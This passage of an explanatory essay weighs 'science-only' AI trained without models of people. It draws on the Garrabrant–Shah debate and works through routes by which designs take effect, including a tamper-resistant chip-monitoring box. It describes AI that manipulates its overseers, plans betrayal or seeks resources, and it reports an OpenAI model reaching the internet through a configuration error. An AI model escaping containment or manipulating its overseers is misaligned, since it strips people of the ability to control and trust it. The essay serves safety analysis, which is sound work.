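The critic gave the example of asking an AI for a faster computer processor. The AI would need to know how today's chip factories work, which tools are on sale and what counts as a working processor. A general AI could also buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The critic thought only a few very narrow parts of this job would be the same in the octopuses' universe. The author conceded that this might be a big problem, but still thought it was worth finding out how much a sandboxed AI could do.

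The octopus test is much stricter than science-only AI needs to be. Hubinger's version could study real chemistry, which an AI would need to design a drug. But relaxing the test doesn't remove the commercial problem. Another commenter expected developers to keep adding information. An AI for theoretical mathematics doesn't need to know anything about the world, but one that cures cancer needs physics, chemistry and mammalian biology, and one that wins a war or an election needs to know how society works. When these systems compete, the one with more complete and up-to-date information will probably win.

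In the earlier alignment tax example, a cost of 10 percent of revenue deterred all five developers. Giving up every product that deals with people would cost most companies far more. A developer might still build a science-only AI alongside its other models, but that wouldn't make the other models safer.

### Garrabrant and Shah compare the risks

In 2021, Garrabrant and Shah discussed their disagreement. Garrabrant claimed that developers might be able to train an AI to do advanced science without human models, that this might be safer, and that such an AI might be enough to save the world. He gave the last claim only a small probability, but thought the combination was still likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. If the probabilities were 50, 60 and 10 percent, for example, there would be a 3 percent chance that all three claims were true.

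Since 2019, his main reason for wanting to avoid human models had become the difficulty of supervising a system that thinks about people. He thought researchers might, with 20 years of serious work, learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or people. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI that was thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them.

Shah was more optimistic about supervision, which includes grading an AI's reasoning as well as its results. But he came to accept that this grading would give a physics AI much more information about people. His made-up figures were ten times as much for the physics AI and perhaps 1 percent more for an AI that worked in sales. Science-only AI therefore has a problem that a sales AI doesn't. It may reason in ways people don't understand if they grade only its results, but it learns about them if they also grade its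 reasoning.

Shah largely accepted that a science system slightly smarter than people would be safer if it knew little about them, because it couldn't plan a successful betrayal. He found a far more intelligent system much more frightening, because if it had goals and wanted more resources, it would have a reason to learn about the outside world and might learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on such a system forever.

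Shah guessed offhand that the usual approach, in which AI learns from people and works under their supervision, was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as science-only AI. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with any existing plan, so he wanted researchers to explore both. They disagreed mainly about how badly the usual approach would go, and therefore about whether an unlikely alternative was worth the effort.

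### Four routes from a design to an effect

Both of Shah's futures put the science-only AI at one end of the range, with either one actor or nearly the whole world deciding the outcome. Its designs could also take effect through the cases in between:

| Route | Pure engineering | Needs knowledge of people | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use by the operator | Designing, testing and running the device | How staff make mistakes, and how rivals and governments will react | The operator's own staff |
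| Hand-over to a chokepoint actor | Designing a part that fits existing products | Whether the company gains, and what its users will put up with | The company's managers and product teams |
| Self-spreading fix | Building the organism and modelling resistance | Consent, and how people move or protect animals | Governments, local scientists and residents |
| Verification tool | Building the sensor, the seal and the proof of secrecy | How a cheat would get round it, and what rivals will sign | Inspectors, hired attackers and diplomats |

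**Direct use** needs the least help. A developer could check the proof for its isolation program by computer and install the program the same day, making everyone a little safer from its agents. Its staff would have to supply the knowledge about people, such as which settings their colleagues tend to get wrong. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September exploited a configuration error, which a proof about the program alone wouldn't have covered.

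Direct use is much harder if the aim is to stop other developers. Arbital's behaviourist genie could perhaps design the machines for a pivotal act, but its operators would have to outwit the people hiding their chips themselves. In the 2021 discussion, one participant suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to gain influence over the world. Shah doubted this, unless the inventor already belonged to a major power. Others couldn't see how to do it without enormous numbers of deaths, and pointed out that whoever took control would still have to make AI safe.

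A chokepoint actor can do much of this human work for the AI's operator. Suppose a science-only AI wrote a replacement for Brotli, the compression program, with a proof that no input could let an attacker run code. A browser maker could send it to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would never notice. Engineers can measure whether the replacement makes pages load more slowly, but someone has to judge how much delay visitors will tolerate. The company also has to decide whether to maintain a program that none of its staff wrote. The operator needs to persuade only one company, but that company might refuse for reasons unrelated to the design.

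Engineering alone achieves the most when a fix spreads by itself. A science-only AI could choose a target gene that tolerates few changes, estimate how quickly resistance would emerge and design a gene drive that dies out after some generations. Its forecast could still be badly wrong if it ignored what people do. British farmers, for example, moved sick rabbits to spread myxomatosis, and New Zealand farmers smuggled in the rabbit calicivirus. An AI could treat some human behaviour as plain data, such as the number of lorries that cross a border each day, without modelling anyone's mind. Predicting which farmers would break the law would be much harder. Local scientists would still need to monitor the drive wherever it spread, and governments there would need to decide whether to allow it.

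**Verification tools** suit a science-only AI better than the other routes do in one respect. Rivals of the people who commissioned the design have to accept it, and they have good reason to suspect a trick. As with Kumar and Garrabrant's transit design, the rivals' approval would be worth more if the AI knew nothing about them. They would first have to satisfy themselves that the developer had kept the AI ignorant of people, perhaps by inspecting its training data.

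### From blueprint to inspected data centre

A hypothetical box that inspectors attach to the cables between AI chips would check that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model. Its parts resemble ones that Baker and Harack, with their colleagues, have proposed. It takes a random sample of the traffic, calculates short codes from it and signs each record with a secret key. A mesh of fine wires lines the case, and cutting the mesh erases the key.

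Both of the abilities in Kumar and Garrabrant's question would help. A theorem prover could show that the program inside never releases anything except the codes. Atomically precise manufacturing could produce a seal with a pattern too fine for anyone to copy, which inspectors could compare with their own record of it. The AI could do most of this work without a human model, yet seven of the nine stages need someone else's agreement:

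| Stage | Who does the work | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say what the box must detect and keep secret | Engineers and inspectors | Nobody |
| 2. Design the box and prove its program correct | The AI | Nobody |
| 3. Build prototypes and attack them | A laboratory and hired attackers | The chipmaker, to share details of its connections |
| 4. Examine the design | Experts from each state | Both governments, to trust it |
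| 5. Write the rules for using it | Diplomats | Both governments, and any parliament that must ratify them |
| 6. Manufacture the boxes | A factory that both states watch | The factory's owner and its government |
| 7. Install them | Technicians | Data-centre owners, and customers whose traffic the boxes sample |
| 8. Inspect them | Inspectors | The host state, to let them in |
| 9. Respond to an alarm | Governments | The states that would have to impose a penalty |

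The first stage needs no outside agreement, but a mistake there can ruin every later stage. If the engineers ask for a box that nobody can open unnoticed, the AI can consider drills, acids, X-rays and extreme cold. It wouldn't think of a technician who takes a bribe, a driver who swaps the box on the way, or a host who sets off a fire alarm to get the inspectors out of the building. The hired attackers in stage 3 have to think of these, and the engineers then have to turn the attackers' findings into new requirements for the AI.

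Each state will worry that the other has tampered with the boxes at the factory. One answer is to let each side pick some at random, take them apart and destroy them. If 20 of 1,000 boxes are deliberately faulty and inspectors open 100, they have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. This works only if they can recognise a doctored box, which is easier when the design is simple.

Installing the boxes could require decisions from thousands of owners, but a government that had signed the agreement could replace those decisions with one by ordering its data centres to accept the boxes. At the last stage, the box must catch cheats often enough to pass the detection threshold, and the other states must be willing to impose the penalty.

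If each of the seven agreements had a 90 percent chance, and they were independent, all seven would succeed about 48 percent of the time. If a brilliant design made both governments almost certain to trust it and to sign the rules, raising stages 4 and 5 to 99 percent, the overall chance would rise to about 58 percent. The agreements aren't independent, though, since a government that badly wanted the deal would push the later stages through. That makes the political decision matter even more, and the quality of the blueprint somewhat less.

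Faster design has a similar limit. If the design took one year and everything else took six, an AI that finished the design in a day would cut the total from seven years to six. The time saved could matter more if the design were done in advance, because governments sometimes become willing to agree suddenly, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev.

### What others could do with the designs

The fewer people a design needs to work, the easier it is to misuse. Someone who steals the blueprint for a self-spreading organism may need only a laboratory to use it. Stolen plans for a chip monitor are far less dangerous, though they might reveal a weakness that helps someone cheat, or let someone adapt the monitor to spy on ordinary internet traffic. Bostrom's arithmetic about many capable actors applies most strongly to designs that the operator could use alone.

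A science-only AI with no model of human minds could still design weapons. A system that can design a vaccine probably has a good deal of information about how germs infect people, and it could produce a dangerous design without any information about its intended use. A general model can learn what people object to and refuse requests for that reason. A science-only AI would have little basis for refusing, so its operator would have to check every task and control who could submit them. Filters could block known toxins, but redesigned proteins have got past DNA screening software, which suggests that a list would miss some dangerous designs.

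Hubinger also warns that science-only AI might produce technology, such as cheaper chips, that makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. He links this danger to Bostrom's vulnerable world. He says science-only AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that can't help with alignment work, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning AI means thinking about what people want. He suggests concentrating on applications that could help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, though he is quite unsure whether that would work.

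His claim may not hold for some parts of safety research. Kumar and Garrabrant list several that don't need a model of humans, including secure containment, ways to measure side effects, and methods to stop an AI exploiting a badly written task. The proof for the isolation program would count as containment work. It could make an AI with bad goals less dangerous, though it wouldn't show anyone how to give an AI good ones. The chip monitor could make it easier for states to agree on a slowdown while researchers worked on the remaining safety problems.

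### Competing with general models

In 2020, Hubinger thought the cost of training a science-only AI would depend on how hard science was for machine learning compared with language. General models have since become strong at both. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that AI passed a bar exam in 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and helped to write new proofs in 2025, and that Claude Mythos then found previously unknown flaws in software. He emphasises that the same underlying technology produced all these results.

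Clark's company sells such models, but the pattern is still a problem for a restricted system. Language models learned mathematics and programming largely from text that people wrote, so they learned a great deal about people along with science. A developer that left out this text would also lose most of the world's scientific writing. It could try to filter out everything that reveals how people think, but one commenter on the sandbox proposal expected that removing what the text only implies would be extremely hard. A researcher who had run a project on AI for science eventually concluded that safe scientific assistants in a box were no longer possible without a dramatic change in how developers build AI.

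Narrow systems are the main exception. In the 2021 discussion, Shah cited AlphaFold as a system that already did superhuman scientific work without modelling people. But a general model can use AlphaFold as a tool, and a company can sell the combination to customers who also want help with the rest of the job.

A science-only AI might still find buyers who care more about trust than ability. A government that had to accept a rival's chip monitor might pay extra for one designed by an AI that knew nothing about the inspectors. That market would be small, and most of the money in AI comes from people who want systems that understand them.

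In 2021, Shah suggested that it was worth pushing AI towards work that needs little knowledge of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. This is a more modest goal than building a science-only AI. A single funder could start on it without anyone else's agreement, but other companies could still build AI for sales.
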